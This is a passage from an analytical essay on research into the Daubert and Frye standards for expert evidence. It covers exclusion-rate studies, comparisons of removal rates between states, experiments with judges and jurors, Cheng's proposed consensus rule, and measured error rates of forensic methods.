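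Lawyers for Civil Justice's *The Early Returns Are In* summarizes a law review article by three lawyers, one of whom helps lead the group's work on Rule 702. They find that the amendment is having a "major impact" and that most federal appeals courts have moved away from their earlier mistakes.

Ta and colleagues did find a change in what judges write. After the amendment, the share of decisions that cited a presumption in favor of admission fell from 35 percent to 13 percent, and the share that seemed to put the burden on the wrong party fell from 56 percent to 31 percent. But judges fully admitted the challenged testimony about as often, in 45 percent of decisions before the amendment and 42 percent after it. Complete exclusions fell from 22 percent to 3 percent (one decision), while mixed results rose from 33 percent to 56 percent. There were too few decisions for these figures to be strong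 evidence about outcomes.

In CRA's larger sample, judges excluded at least part of a damages expert's testimony in about 46 percent of 159 decisions in 2024, compared with 41 percent in each of the two previous years. The rate was higher before the amendment, at 49 percent in 2021, according to CRA's previous edition. CRA concludes that the amendment has had no material impact on exclusion rates.

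Exclusion rates from different studies are hard to compare, even when the studies cover nearly the same subject. Sundararaman and Tyler, in *A Detailed Study of Court Decisions on Admissibility of Intellectual Property Damages*, found an exclusion rate of only 24 percent for damages experts between 2015 and 2020, mostly in patent cases. They counted nearly 1,300 decisions in just over 400 court orders, about three per order. If a judge upholds three of four objections to an expert's report, a researcher who counts objections records an exclusion rate of 75 percent, while one who counts any partial exclusion as an exclusion records 100 percent.

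The counts by CRA and by Ta and colleagues cover only patent cases. CRA's experts estimate damages, and a judge can strike one of their calculations and leave the rest. An opinion that a drug causes autism is harder to exclude in part, so the amendment may have had more effect in cases like the Tylenol litigation.

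## Comparisons between states that changed their standard and states that did not

Exclusion rates before and after *Daubert* reflect everything that changed in the courts during those years, including which experts lawyers chose to hire. Comparing states can remove some of these other influences. *Daubert* did not bind state courts, which hear most injury lawsuits. Indiana and North Carolina moved to a similar standard in 1995, Connecticut and Tennessee in 1997, and Alaska in 1999, while New York, Florida, Michigan and several others still used *Frye* in 2000. Researchers can therefore look for something that changed in Connecticut after 1997 but not in New York. Economists call this a natural experiment because researchers did not assign which states would change their standard.

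### Removal from state to federal court

State trial judges publish few of their opinions, and most lawsuits settle, so researchers need another outcome to compare. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, used the rate of removal, which is how often defendants move cases from state to federal court. A defendant can usually remove an injury case if the parties come from different states and enough money is at stake (more than $75,000 at the time), but must do so within thirty days of receiving the lawsuit.

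When a defendant removes a case from state to federal court, the federal court still applies the state's law on liability, but it uses the federal rules of evidence. A defendant sued in a *Frye* state can therefore get the *Daubert* standard by removing the case. In a state that has adopted *Daubert*, removal doesn't change the standard. The removal rate in a state should therefore fall after the state adopts *Daubert* if defendants think it is stricter than *Frye* on plaintiffs' experts, and rise if they think it is more lenient.

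Defendants also care about federal procedure, the quality of the judges and possible bias against outsiders. In a 1981 survey, 55 percent of out-of-state defense lawyers preferred federal court and 45 percent state court. The removal rate at any one time therefore reveals little about expert evidence, but a change in the rate just after a state changes its standard is more informative.

Removal has an advantage over counts of rulings because it happens before most settlements, and usually before the defendant knows how strong the plaintiff's evidence is. It also has an advantage over surveys, because lawyers have a client's money at stake when they decide whether to remove a case.

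### How difference-in-differences works

Cheng and Yoon first compared Connecticut with five New York counties across Long Island Sound. Connecticut switched from *Frye* to *Daubert* in May 1997, and New York kept *Frye* throughout. The table gives removals as a percentage of all injury and other tort suits filed in state court.

| Year | Connecticut | New York counties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
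| 1995 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 1996 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 1997 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 1998 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 1999 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 2000 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The rates are tiny because defendants cannot remove most of these suits to federal court. If two Connecticut drivers collide, for example, a suit between them has to stay in state court.

Leave out 1997, the year of the switch. Connecticut's average rate went from 0.31 percent in the three years before to 0.30 percent in the three years after, a fall of 0.01 points. The New York average went from 0.57 to 0.71, a rise of 0.14 points. The method, called difference-in-differences, takes New York's change as an estimate of what would have happened in Connecticut without the switch, and subtracts it:

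−0.01 − 0.14 = −0.15.

If Connecticut's removal rate had followed New York's, it would have risen to 0.45 percent. The actual rate was 0.30 percent, a third lower, or about 57 removals a year instead of about 85. We would expect a lower rate if defendants think *Daubert* is stricter.

The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two places and any change that affected both equally. The remainder is the effect of the switch only if the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. That cannot be observed, but researchers can check whether the rates moved in parallel before the switch. These rates did not, since the gap between them grew from 0.14 points in 1994 to 0.46 in 1996, while both places used Frye. By 2000 the gap was 0.51, so most of the widening came before Connecticut switched. If 1996 is the only "before" year, the result reverses, because the gap averaged 0.41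 points after the switch.

Cheng and Yoon reported no statistically significant difference between the two places. This is unsurprising, because the comparison used only one rate per place per year and Connecticut had only 48 to 64 removals a year.

### Sixteen states

They then extended the comparison to 16 states from 1994 to 2000. Their statistical model gives each state its own baseline and each year its own nationwide effect, and estimates how a state's removal rate differs when it uses *Daubert*. They estimated that the rate fell by 0.005 percentage points, which is practically zero. Without these adjustments, the removal rate was about 0.19 points higher under *Daubert*, but this was because the states differed in other ways.

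Cheng and Yoon concluded that the choice between the two standards makes no practical difference. They suggested that *Daubert* had its effect by making judges more aware of junk science, whichever test their state used. If so, reformers would do better to teach judges about science than to argue over the wording of the test.

The study's margin of error ran from a fall of 0.18 percentage points to a rise of 0.17. The typical rate under Frye was about 0.8 percent, so the study could have missed a change of about a fifth in either direction. Disputed science matters in only some of these suits, so a small change in the overall rate could reflect a large change among the defendants who had reason to care about the standard.

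If judges in Frye states did become stricter after 1993, the comparison states received part of the treatment too. Difference-in-differences would then not measure any effect *Daubert* had on all the states together. We would therefore see a near-zero estimate whether *Daubert* had made judges stricter everywhere or had changed nothing.

Researchers also cannot always tell which standard a state was using. Cheng and Yoon counted North Carolina as a *Daubert* state from 1995 because its appeals courts often read the state's test as the *Daubert* test, but in 2004 its highest court held that the two were distinct. Other states adopted *Daubert* without *Joiner* or *Kumho Tire*. If some of the changes recorded in the data were not real, the estimated effect will tend to be too small.

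### The opposite answer from the same records

Jurs and DeVito (2013), in *The Stricter Standard*, found the result implausible and reexamined the same federal and state records, covering about four million cases from 1990 to 2000. They expected that if defendants think *Daubert* is stricter, removals from Frye states should have risen after the federal courts adopted *Daubert* in 1993, then fallen in any state that later adopted it.

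In 13 states that used *Frye* in 1993, the probability that a tort case in federal court had arrived by removal rose from 26 percent before the *Daubert* decision to 33 percent after it. Removals also rose from 0.45 to 0.53 percent of state filings. In a comparison of the five of these states that later adopted *Daubert* with the eight that did not, adoption lowered the probability from 30 percent to 25 percent, close to its level before 1993.

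The rise after 1993 is the weaker finding because it has no comparison group. Every federal court changed its standard on the same day, so the rise could have another cause. Lawyers concentrate on one industry for a few years and then another, and an industry with mostly out-of-state companies will produce more removals.

Jurs and DeVito looked at Arkansas and Oregon, which had adopted tests like *Daubert* before the federal courts did. They reasoned that defendants there had been staying in state court to get the stricter test, and lost that reason in 1993. Removals to federal court should therefore have risen in these states too, and they did rise in an analysis that combined the two with eight Frye states. But if the theory predicts a rise in both kinds of state, a nationwide rise with an unrelated cause would fit it equally well. New Mexico would have been a better test because it adopted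 *Daubert* in the same year as the federal courts, so removing a case gave defendants no advantage on this point before or after. But the data for New Mexico begin only in 1993.

The fall in removals after states adopted Daubert has a comparison group, but the fall appears only when removals are measured as a share of federal cases. The study found no significant effect when it measured them as a share of state filings. It attributes this to the small number of removals and the short periods available: Indiana and North Carolina have only one year of data between the federal change and their own, and Alaska has only one year after its change. But the federal data cover the same states and years, so the short periods alone don't explain why the two measures give different results.

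The share of federal cases that defendants removed from state court is also harder to interpret, because it depends on how many cases plaintiffs file in federal court. Suppose a federal court has 1,000 tort cases, 260 that defendants removed and 740 that plaintiffs filed there. If plaintiffs filed 200 fewer, the removed share would rise from 26 percent to 32.5 percent (260 of 800), even if defendants did nothing differently. That rise is about as large as the one after 1993. Plaintiffs might avoid federal court because they think *Daubert* is stricter, which would support the general conclusion, but they might also have other reasons.

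### What was wrong with the earlier study

Jurs and DeVito make three criticisms of Cheng and Yoon. The first is that they could not reproduce the removal rates. They matched nearly all the removal counts for Connecticut and New York, but only by leaving out product liability, harm to land, and assault, libel and slander. In the national data, their own calculation agreed with 15 of the 170 published rates.

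This is a serious problem because scientific experts matter most in product liability suits. Cheng and Yoon had mentioned that courts classified these suits inconsistently, so removal rates for them alone often exceeded 100 percent. That might explain why they would leave these suits out of the removals, but they did not say they had done so, and they still counted the suits in the total filings they divided by.

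The recount also undermines one of Cheng and Yoon's side arguments. In their figures, removals in five Midwestern and Plains states fell to a low in 1995 and then recovered. They speculated that this happened because defendants were at first unsure what *Daubert* would mean, since early press coverage called it a victory for plaintiffs. In the recount, Michigan's rate for 1995 is 1.01 percent instead of 0.49, and the low disappears.

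But when Jurs and DeVito ran the 16-state analysis on their own corrected figures, they also found no significant effect of state adoption.

Their second criticism is that the 16 states include Arkansas and Oregon, where they expect *Daubert* to have the opposite effect, so the effects would cancel out. This seems mistaken, because the analysis starts in 1994 and both states used a test like *Daubert* for the whole period. The model gives each state its own baseline, so the estimate comes from the five states that switched, and a state that never changed its standard can only help to establish the nationwide trend.

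The third criticism is that one rate per state per year is too little data to find a small effect. Jurs and DeVito repeated the Connecticut comparison with yearly rates and with every case entered separately. With yearly rates, they found a drop of 0.14 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in three. With separate cases, they found a drop of about 0.13 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance 0.6 percent of the time.

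The calculation treats thousands of Connecticut cases as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All the cases in a given year share whatever else was happening in Connecticut that year, and the state changed its standard only once. Similarly, if one school tries a new textbook and another does not, testing 10,000 pupils instead of 100 gives a more precise average for each school, but it does not help us tell whether the textbook or a new principal caused the difference. The same problem affects Jurs and DeVito's other case-level results, including the fall after state adoption, which depends on five changes of standard.

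The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found a nationwide effect of state adoption when measuring removals against state filings. The other results in *The Stricter Standard* are some evidence that litigants regard *Daubert* as the tougher test, but not the unequivocal demonstration that the paper claims.

### The experts lawyers hire

If a state's switch to *Daubert* makes judges stricter, lawyers should respond by hiring experts who are more likely to survive a challenge. In *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, Helland and Klick (2009) studied a large set of state court cases and found very little evidence that adoption changed the observable characteristics of the experts in civil suits. The result was the same for product liability cases alone, where complaints about junk science have been especially common.

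This is evidence against the idea that state adoption of *Daubert* drives weak experts out of the market, at least if weak experts differ from strong ones in ways that appear in court records. But much of what judges assess under *Daubert* would not show up in an expert's observable characteristics. A toxicologist with the same degree and experience might run a test she would previously have skipped, or decline to give an opinion that the studies do not support. Robert Joiner's lawyers could have hired experts with better credentials and still had no study linking PCBs to cancer in adult mice.

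### Delaware

Waters and Hodge studied one state's courts for the National Center for State Courts in *The Effects of the Daubert Trilogy in Delaware Superior Court*. They chose Delaware because it was one of only nine states that had fully adopted *Daubert*, *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire*, having done so in 1999. They read civil and criminal case files and interviewed lawyers and judges. The study was a pilot, partly meant to test whether such research was feasible, since nobody had found a reliable way to identify cases in which lawyers file *Daubert* motions.

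According to Jurs and DeVito, who cite a 2006 summary of the project, the researchers interviewed 20 lawyers and 13 judges. They concluded that judges were trying to screen experts more actively, but that the overall impact had been "minimal" compared with the original fears. They also concluded that the new standard had not caused excessive cost or delay.

However, a change would have been hard to detect in Delaware. Its courts had begun moving toward similar standards by 1989, when a judge in a serial murder trial excluded testimony about DNA probabilities as unreliable. The official switch ten years later may have changed little because judges were already screening experts this way. The study also had no comparison state, so its results could reflect other changes in Delaware's courts as well as the switch.

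### Whether verdicts became more accurate

Researchers can use removal rates to infer what litigants believe about a standard, and records of experts to learn whom lawyers hire, but neither can show whether more verdicts were correct. Cheng and Yoon argue that lawyers are good at predicting what courts will do, and cite a study in which appellate lawyers predicted Supreme Court decisions with 92 percent accuracy, against 53 percent for academics. They note that the sample was small. But even if a lawyer predicts a judge's rulings perfectly, those rulings may not be what the evidence justifies.

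A defendant benefits when a judge excludes the plaintiff's expert, whether or not the expert is right. If federal judges excluded more of the reliable experts than state judges did, but no more of the unreliable ones, defendants would still prefer federal court and removals would rise. To find out whether a stricter standard makes verdicts more accurate, researchers would need cases in which they know independently whether the product caused the injury. Court filing records do not contain that information.

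## Surveys and experiments with judges

Researchers have also studied judges directly. They can use surveys to find out whether judges understand the *Daubert* factors, and they can plant a flaw in an expert's study to see whether judges notice it.

### Whether judges understand the factors

In *Daubert*, Rehnquist suspected that some federal judges would not know what falsifiability meant. In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) tested this suspicion on a representative sample of 400 state judges. They interviewed the judges by telephone, then asked more questions by telephone or mail. Response rates were 71 and 81 percent, which is high for busy officials.

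The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, whichever standard their own state used. But only 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability, and only 4 percent clearly understood error rates. They had more trouble with these two factors than with peer review or general acceptance. These two may be harder to explain because they require some grasp of how a claim could turn out to be wrong, while a judge can explain peer review by describing what a journal does and general acceptance by describing what a profession believes.

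The figures count only judges who clearly understood the concepts, so they probably understate what judges can do in practice. A judge who struggles with the word "falsifiability" may still notice that nobody put the defendant in the car and took measurements. Misunderstanding error rates is more serious, because the judge may ask a sensible question and misread the answer. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2019) retells a story from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. In 2008 a firearms examiner proposed to testify that shell casings from a crime scene matched a gun found under the defendant's bed. Rakoff asked for the examiner's own error rate and the method's. The examiner answered, "Zero." A judge who understands error rates would suspect that nobody had measured this one, but a judge who doesn't might think the method was perfect.

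### What federal judges reported

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all active federal trial judges in 1991 and again in 1998. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compares the answers of the 335 judges who responded to the first survey and the 303 who responded to the second. Each judge described their most recent civil trial with expert witnesses. In the 1998 survey, the Center warned judges not to substitute an earlier, more interesting case.

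Judges limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25 percent of the 1991 trials and 41 percent of the 1998 trials. Krafka and colleagues think the real increase was larger, because a case that ended when the judge excluded every expert could not appear in the sample. The article describes these percentages at one point as shares of all the trials and at another as shares of the trials in which the judge ruled on admissibility. Nobody disputed admissibility in 46 percent of the 1998 trials, so if the 41 percent refers to all trials, judges limited testimony in about three-quarters of the disputed ones.

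The judges could give several reasons for each exclusion.

| Reason for limiting or excluding testimony in 1998 | Share of trials with an exclusion |
|---|---|
| Not relevant | 47% |
| Witness not qualified | 42% |
| Would not help the jury | 40% |
| Unreliable facts or data | 22% |
| More prejudicial than informative | 21% |
| Unreliable principles or methods | 18% |
| Not generally accepted, not peer reviewed, or not tested enough | under 8% |
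| Theory not falsifiable, or error rate unknown or too high | under 2% |

The leading reasons in 1991 were much the same, so judges were excluding more testimony on mostly traditional grounds. Federal judges almost never cited the factors that state judges found hardest to understand. Lack of understanding may not be the whole explanation, because a lawyer has little reason to ask for an error rate when, for example, a family doctor describes a broken leg. Doctors and other health specialists made up 43 percent of the experts at these trials, and economists another 12 percent. Chemists, toxicologists and other scientific specialists were under 8 percent.

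Among judges who had served before *Daubert*, 60 percent said their procedures had not changed much, and 33 percent said they now admitted expert evidence less often. Lawyers from the same trials noticed more change. Of those with enough experience to compare, 61 percent said judges had become less willing to admit experts. Almost half the lawyers said they now looked more closely at experts' credentials before hiring. This gives some support to Dixon and Gill's idea that lawyers responded by offering better experts.

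The survey also asked how often various problems came up, from 1 (very infrequent) to 5 (very frequent). Judges gave the highest rating, 3.69, to experts who abandon objectivity and argue for the side that hired them. Next came the cost of experts, then testimony of questionable validity, then conflicts between experts that defy reasoned assessment. Lawyers ranked the problems in nearly the same order, and advocacy and expense had also topped the list in 1991.

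Judges ranked poor cross-examination ninth out of twelve problems. This ranking is weak evidence that lawyers catch the flaws in expert testimony, because a judge who doesn't notice a flaw in a study also won't notice that the cross-examiner missed it.

### An experiment with planted flaws

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, asked judges to read a description of an expert's psychological research and decide whether to admit it. They varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the research and its internal validity, meaning how well the study's design supported a conclusion about cause and effect. Some judges read about a valid study, and others about a study with a confound, a missing control group or possible experimenter bias.

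An invented study of whether a violent film makes viewers aggressive can illustrate these flaws. If the researchers show the violent film in a hot room and a peaceful film in a cool one, the study has a confound, because the heat might explain any difference in aggression. If everyone watches the violent film, the study has no control group to show how aggressive people would have been without it. If the person rating aggression knows which film each viewer saw, experimenter bias may lead that person to find the expected difference even if it isn't there.

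Seventeen percent of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and it made no difference whether the study was valid. They were strict and rejected most of the sound research along with most of the flawed research. If 100 experts came before them, 50 with sound studies and 50 with flawed ones, the judges would admit about 17, and about half of those would have flawed studies, the same proportion as before screening. The jury would hear fewer experts, but their testimony would be no more reliable on average.

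Publication in a peer-reviewed journal did not affect the judges' decisions either. This is odd, because a judge doesn't need to understand a study to check whether a journal published it. The judges may have thought, with some reason, that peer review is weak evidence of quality, but then they needed to examine the study's design more closely.

The judges' decisions did correlate with how valid they thought the study was, but also with their views on how well jurors can evaluate science and how well cross-examination and opposing experts expose bad methods. It seems the judges were trying to apply the right test but were poor at recognizing which studies passed it.

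In a real case, the opposing lawyer would help the judge by filing a motion that pointed out the missing control group, and the judge would only have to decide whether the criticism was correct. Courts depend on this help, because the federal judges in the 1998 survey raised an undisputed admissibility issue in only 3 percent of cases. However, the lawyer has to find the flaw first. *The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) cites a 2019 experiment by Chorn and Kovera in which the reliability and validity of psychological evidence did not influence the decisions of judges, attorneys or mock jurors.

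### What training changes

In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did. But training made no difference to how judges rated the studies with a missing control group or possible experimenter bias. A course on scientific method may therefore help judges catch some kinds of error but not others.

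In a more recent survey of judges about forensic evidence, CSAFE (2025), a research center for forensic statistics, found that judges with more extensive training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported excluding a higher percentage of evidence. Training may have caused this, but judges who already distrusted forensic evidence may also have sought out more training. A higher exclusion rate also does not show better judgment, since some judges rejected sound and flawed studies alike.

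On average, the judges in this survey underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods. Laypeople, lawyers and some forensic practitioners underestimated them by much more.

### Jurors and cross-examination

Blackmun expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to counter "shaky but admissible" testimony. The juror experiments Cheng reviews suggest that this works for some flaws. In a 2015 study, Austin and Kovera found that jurors took account of a missing control group when the cross-examiner pointed it out. Hans and colleagues found in 2011 that jurors could understand evidence about mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers.

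Jurors did worse with subtler criticisms. According to Cheng, they appear to miss arguments about confounds and about researchers who knew which result to expect. Levett and Kovera studied arguments about confounds in an experiment with opposing experts. In a 1999 experiment involving a hostile workplace case, superficial cues influenced how valid mock jurors thought an expert's testimony was, but the quality of the evidence did not.

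Judges' training and lawyers' cross-examination therefore seem to help with different flaws. Trained judges were better at spotting a confound, which jurors tended to miss even after someone explained it. Training did not help judges notice a missing control group, but a cross-examiner could get jurors to see it. Neither seems to have helped much with experimenter bias. These results come from a handful of experiments, mostly on psychological research, so the pattern may not hold for toxicology or tire failure.

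The judge's screening may also affect how jurors treat the evidence that gets through. Schweitzer and Saks found in 2009 that mock jurors were less skeptical of expert evidence when they saw it in a trial than when they saw it elsewhere. One possible reason is that jurors assume the court has approved it. If so, a judge who can't tell sound studies from flawed ones does some harm even when excluding most of both, because jurors will trust the remaining flawed ones too much.

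### Education or deference

In 1993, Joseph Miller and Ronald Allen distinguished two ways an expert can help people who know nothing about a subject. The expert can educate them so they can decide for themselves, or give them an opinion to defer to. *The conceptual challenge of expert evidence* (Allen, 2013) describes trials as mostly educational events, in which the people deciding the facts should be able to understand the evidence and reason about it.

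American courts largely follow this model. Judges tell jurors to assess experts as they would any other witness, and Oklahoma's standard instruction adds that jurors need not surrender their own judgment to witnesses because of their education or training. Under *Daubert*, judges are expected to learn enough science to tell whether an expert's reasoning is sound.

The obvious objection to teaching the subject in court is that a trial is too short. Cheng quotes Allen's own remark that some cases might require months of instruction. The parties' experts also contradict each other, and someone new to the subject is badly placed to say which is right. Learned Hand, later a celebrated judge, wrote in 1901 that courts need experts because jurors are incompetent to decide such questions.

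A neutral expert would help judges understand the testimony, but they seldom appoint one. In the 1998 survey, 74 percent of federal judges said they never appointed their own expert in civil cases, and 91 percent said they never appointed a technical adviser. But 41 percent said they sometimes researched the subject of the testimony themselves. Cheng understands why they do this but points out that it conflicts with the American practice of having the parties supply the evidence.

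Cheng also worries about judges who learn a little science and become overconfident. His example is *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy*, in which Harry Fozzard, a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago, linked a man's heart attack to a nicotine patch. Richard Posner, a judge and former law professor at the same university, upheld the exclusion of Fozzard's testimony. Cheng finds it bizarre for a law professor to correct a medical professor on medicine.

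I find the example only partly convincing. Posner criticized Fozzard for failing to account for other possible causes, and you don't have to be a cardiologist to notice that an explanation is missing. But Posner also drew a medical conclusion he was not qualified to draw when he said it was clear that wearing a patch for three days would have no significant long-run effect on coronary artery disease.

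Education is more likely to help when judges or jurors need to understand one particular mistake. To see why the Norwegian study did not support Robert Joiner's claim about PCBs, a judge only had to learn that it never mentioned PCBs. Jurors can learn what a control group is for in a few minutes. It is much harder to determine whether sibling studies understate the effect of acetaminophen, because that requires knowing what other errors those studies might contain.

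### The consensus rule

Cheng, who had earlier studied removals to federal court with Yoon, concludes that courts should defer to the scientific community. A judge or jury would decide whether that community believes a drug causes a disease, rather than whether the drug does. Under his proposed Rule 702A, the jury would have to treat a specialized fact as established if the relevant community believes it.

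The parties would still hire experts, but the experts would testify about what their field believes. Judges would no longer screen the science for reliability. If the experts disagreed about their field's position, the jury would decide who had described it accurately, using evidence such as National Academies reports and systematic reviews. A position would count as the consensus if reasonable experts, including those who disagree with it, accept that it represents their field.

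In the Bendectin trials, jurors would have heard witnesses describe what epidemiologists concluded from the published studies. If the jurors found that the field considered the drug harmless, they would have had to accept that conclusion. An expert's own reanalysis could not have changed the outcome unless it had persuaded other scientists.

This resembles Frye, but under Frye the judge decides whether a field accepts a method, and the jury may then believe or disbelieve the expert who used it. Under the consensus rule, the jury decides what the field believes about the fact itself and then has to follow it. When scientists are divided, Frye excludes the expert, so a plaintiff who needs that expert loses, while Cheng would let the jury decide, preferably by choosing among the positions that scientists hold.

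Appeals courts would also decide, without deferring to the trial judge, whether any reasonable jury could doubt the consensus. Their answer would bind later courts until the science changed. This would prevent two judges from reaching opposite conclusions about a settled question and both having their rulings upheld, which *Joiner* allows.

### Objections to following the consensus

The rule helps least when scientists disagree. If there is no consensus on whether acetaminophen causes autism, the Tylenol plaintiffs would go to a jury that had to choose between schools of epidemiologists. Cheng accepts this, saying that a court cannot do much better than a coin flip when the experts are divided. But a court that cannot tell which side is right can rule against the party with the burden of proof. Ending the judge's screening would help plaintiffs in such cases even if their evidence was no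 stronger.

The rule is also hard to apply to facts about a single event. No community of engineers had an opinion on the Carmichaels' tire. Cheng suggests that the jury could work out what the field would probably have concluded, or could identify the field's accepted method and defer to the expert who applied it. Deferring to the expert would have been risky with Carlson, because his method depended heavily on his own judgment.

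Another objection is that jurors may not be able to identify a consensus. If experts tend to become advocates for whoever hired them, as federal judges complain, they will also exaggerate how many colleagues agree with them. A juror can compare such a claim with a published review more easily than evaluate a sibling study, so the rule probably makes the task easier. But small or new fields may have no reviews, and the parties can argue about which scientists belong to the field.

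Evans, a sociologist at Cardiff University, would keep a hearing before trial at which the judge uses the consensus to decide who may testify and how much weight the testimony should get. In a later paper, *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) also give judges the job of identifying the consensus, and they call Cheng's proposal one of the most constructive critiques of *Daubert*. An advantage of involving judges is that they can write down their reasons, while a jury usually gives only a verdict. However, Evans's version is closer to *Frye*, and it would give the judge some control over the weight of testimony, which the jury now decides.

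The legal scholar Tony Ward objects to deference on principle. He argues that a verdict must be justified from the point of view of the people who reach it, so it isn't enough that the experts are probably right. Cheng replies that people reasonably rely on experts for much of what they know, and that jurors would still decide all questions of value, such as whether a company was negligent. This seems a good answer for factual questions like whether a chemical causes cancer, because a juror who guesses between two experts has no better justification than one who defers to the field.

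A field can also be wrong about a new idea. Doctors long dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but the two won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Cheng replies that most outsiders who challenge a field are wrong, and that a jury has no good way to pick out the exceptions during a short trial.

### Fields that agree on an untested method

The hardest case for the consensus rule is a field that agrees on a method nobody has tested. Handwriting examiners believed in their method long before anyone measured how often they were right. In 1989 Risinger, Denbeaux and Saks published a well-known criticism of the field, but Cheng concedes that it would not have been enough for courts to reject the examiners under his rule. He thinks the consensus had probably broken down by 2009, when a National Research Council report questioned forensic practices. Even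 then, he would let the jury decide rather than exclude the evidence.

He defends this by saying that judges could not have known in 1989 that the critics were right, and that *Daubert* did little better in practice. Risinger's own count of rulings supports the second point, since criminal defendants rarely won challenges to government experts in federal courts. But the consensus rule would have required jurors to accept the field's beliefs for those twenty years, while under *Daubert* or *Frye* a skeptical juror was at least free to disbelieve a handwriting examiner.

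Some philosophers would let courts depart from a consensus when a field's research is plainly poor. Cheng is reluctant to allow this exception, because a layperson who could judge the quality of the research would not have needed a rule of deferring to the consensus. He compares the exception to letting clinicians override a simple statistical rule for predicting who will be dangerous, which made predictions less accurate in psychologists' studies.

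Whether an exception helps depends on how often the field is right. A hypothetical judge might correct 60 percent of a field's mistakes but also overrule 10 percent of its correct answers. If the field is right on 90 questions out of 100, the judge corrects 6 mistakes and introduces 9, so correct answers fall from 90 to 87. If the field is right on only 60, the judge corrects 24 mistakes and introduces 6, so correct answers rise from 60 to 78.

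The judge would therefore need to know how accurate the field is before deciding whether to defer to it, and practitioners may not be able to tell the judge. Some practitioners in CSAFE's comparison underestimated the error rates of forensic methods by more than judges did.

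## Measured error rates of forensic methods that courts admit

Judges can't find out how accurate a forensic method is by asking the people who use it. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a poll by Murrie and colleagues, who asked 183 forensic examiners how often errors occur in their fields. Some said a false match is impossible, while others thought false matches occur as often as half the time in pattern evidence. When asked for a source, 79 percent could not name one.

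The error rate of a forensic comparison method is, in principle, easy to measure. An examiner who compares bullets, fingerprints or hairs decides whether two samples came from the same gun or person. Researchers can give the examiner samples whose origin only they know, and count the mistakes. Yet fingerprint examiners had testified for about a century before anyone did this on a large scale. These methods are a good test of gatekeeping because courts admitted them for decades when their error rates could have been measured but rarely were.

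### Hair and bite marks

FBI examiners linked defendants to crimes by comparing hairs under a microscope until about 2000, when DNA testing of hair became routine at the bureau. The FBI later identified nearly 3,000 such cases for review. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair* reports that by April 2015 the review had covered 268 trials in which an examiner testified against the defendant, and that the examiner made erroneous statements in 257 of them. At least 35 of the defendants in the 268 trials received the death penalty, and NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, reports errors in 33 of their trials.

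In nearly every trial reviewed, the jury heard false claims about how much a match between hairs proves. The review counted errors of this kind, so it does not show how often examiners matched hairs from different people.

*European exonerations*, a study of wrongful convictions, lists bite-mark comparison and hair microscopy as methods that courts used to accept but that are now substantially discredited, because nobody had validated their basic assumptions. The study cites a count of more than 730 American exonerations involving false or misleading forensic evidence. This count cannot give an error rate, since nobody knows how many correct convictions relied on the same methods.

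### The reports of 2009 and 2016

Two expert panels examined forensic methods more broadly. Fader (2023) reviews both reports in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, a decision of Maryland's highest court about firearms evidence. In 2009 the National Research Council wrote that DNA testing had exposed flaws in other methods that may have helped convict innocent people. It found few peer-reviewed studies establishing that many of those methods were valid.

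Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. They first check features common to every gun of a model, such as the number of grooves in the barrel. If those agree, they look for marks unique to one gun. Their professional association, AFTE, tells them to declare an identification when they see "sufficient agreement", which means more agreement than the best known example from two different guns. AFTE sets no minimum number of matching marks, and the Council criticized that omission.

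The association also does not explain how to recognize marks shared by a batch of guns made with the same tool. In a 2007 study, a researcher found "alarming similarities" between the marks of two pistols shipped to the same shop on the same day. An examiner who mistook shared marks for marks unique to one gun could match a bullet to the wrong pistol.

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), held that a method is valid only if studies have measured its accuracy and shown that examiners reach the same answer when they repeat a comparison and when a colleague does it. It found only one properly designed study of firearms examiners, which no journal had published. According to a summary for prosecutors by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, the report advised judges not to admit bite-mark,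 firearms, footwear or hair comparison, and to tell jurors that fingerprint examination has a high error rate. After several courts relied on the report to limit firearms testimony, the Justice Department published a statement disputing it, HSToday reported.

### Black-box studies

PCAST wanted more "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners samples whose source only the researchers know, and record the answers without asking how the examiners reached them. The design suits skills that people cannot fully explain, such as telling the sex of newly hatched chicks.

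Measured error rates depend heavily on the choice of samples. In a closed-set study, every unknown bullet came from one of the guns provided, so an examiner can pick the closest match. In a closed-set study led by examiner James Hamby, 697 examiners matched bullets to ten gun barrels. They got 10,447 of 10,455 right, could not decide on the other eight, and made no false matches. In an open-set study, some bullets have no match among the samples, as in real cases. In a partly open test in Miami-Dade County, examiners made 4 false matches in 330 comparisons of bullets from different guns and answered "inconclusive" 138 times.

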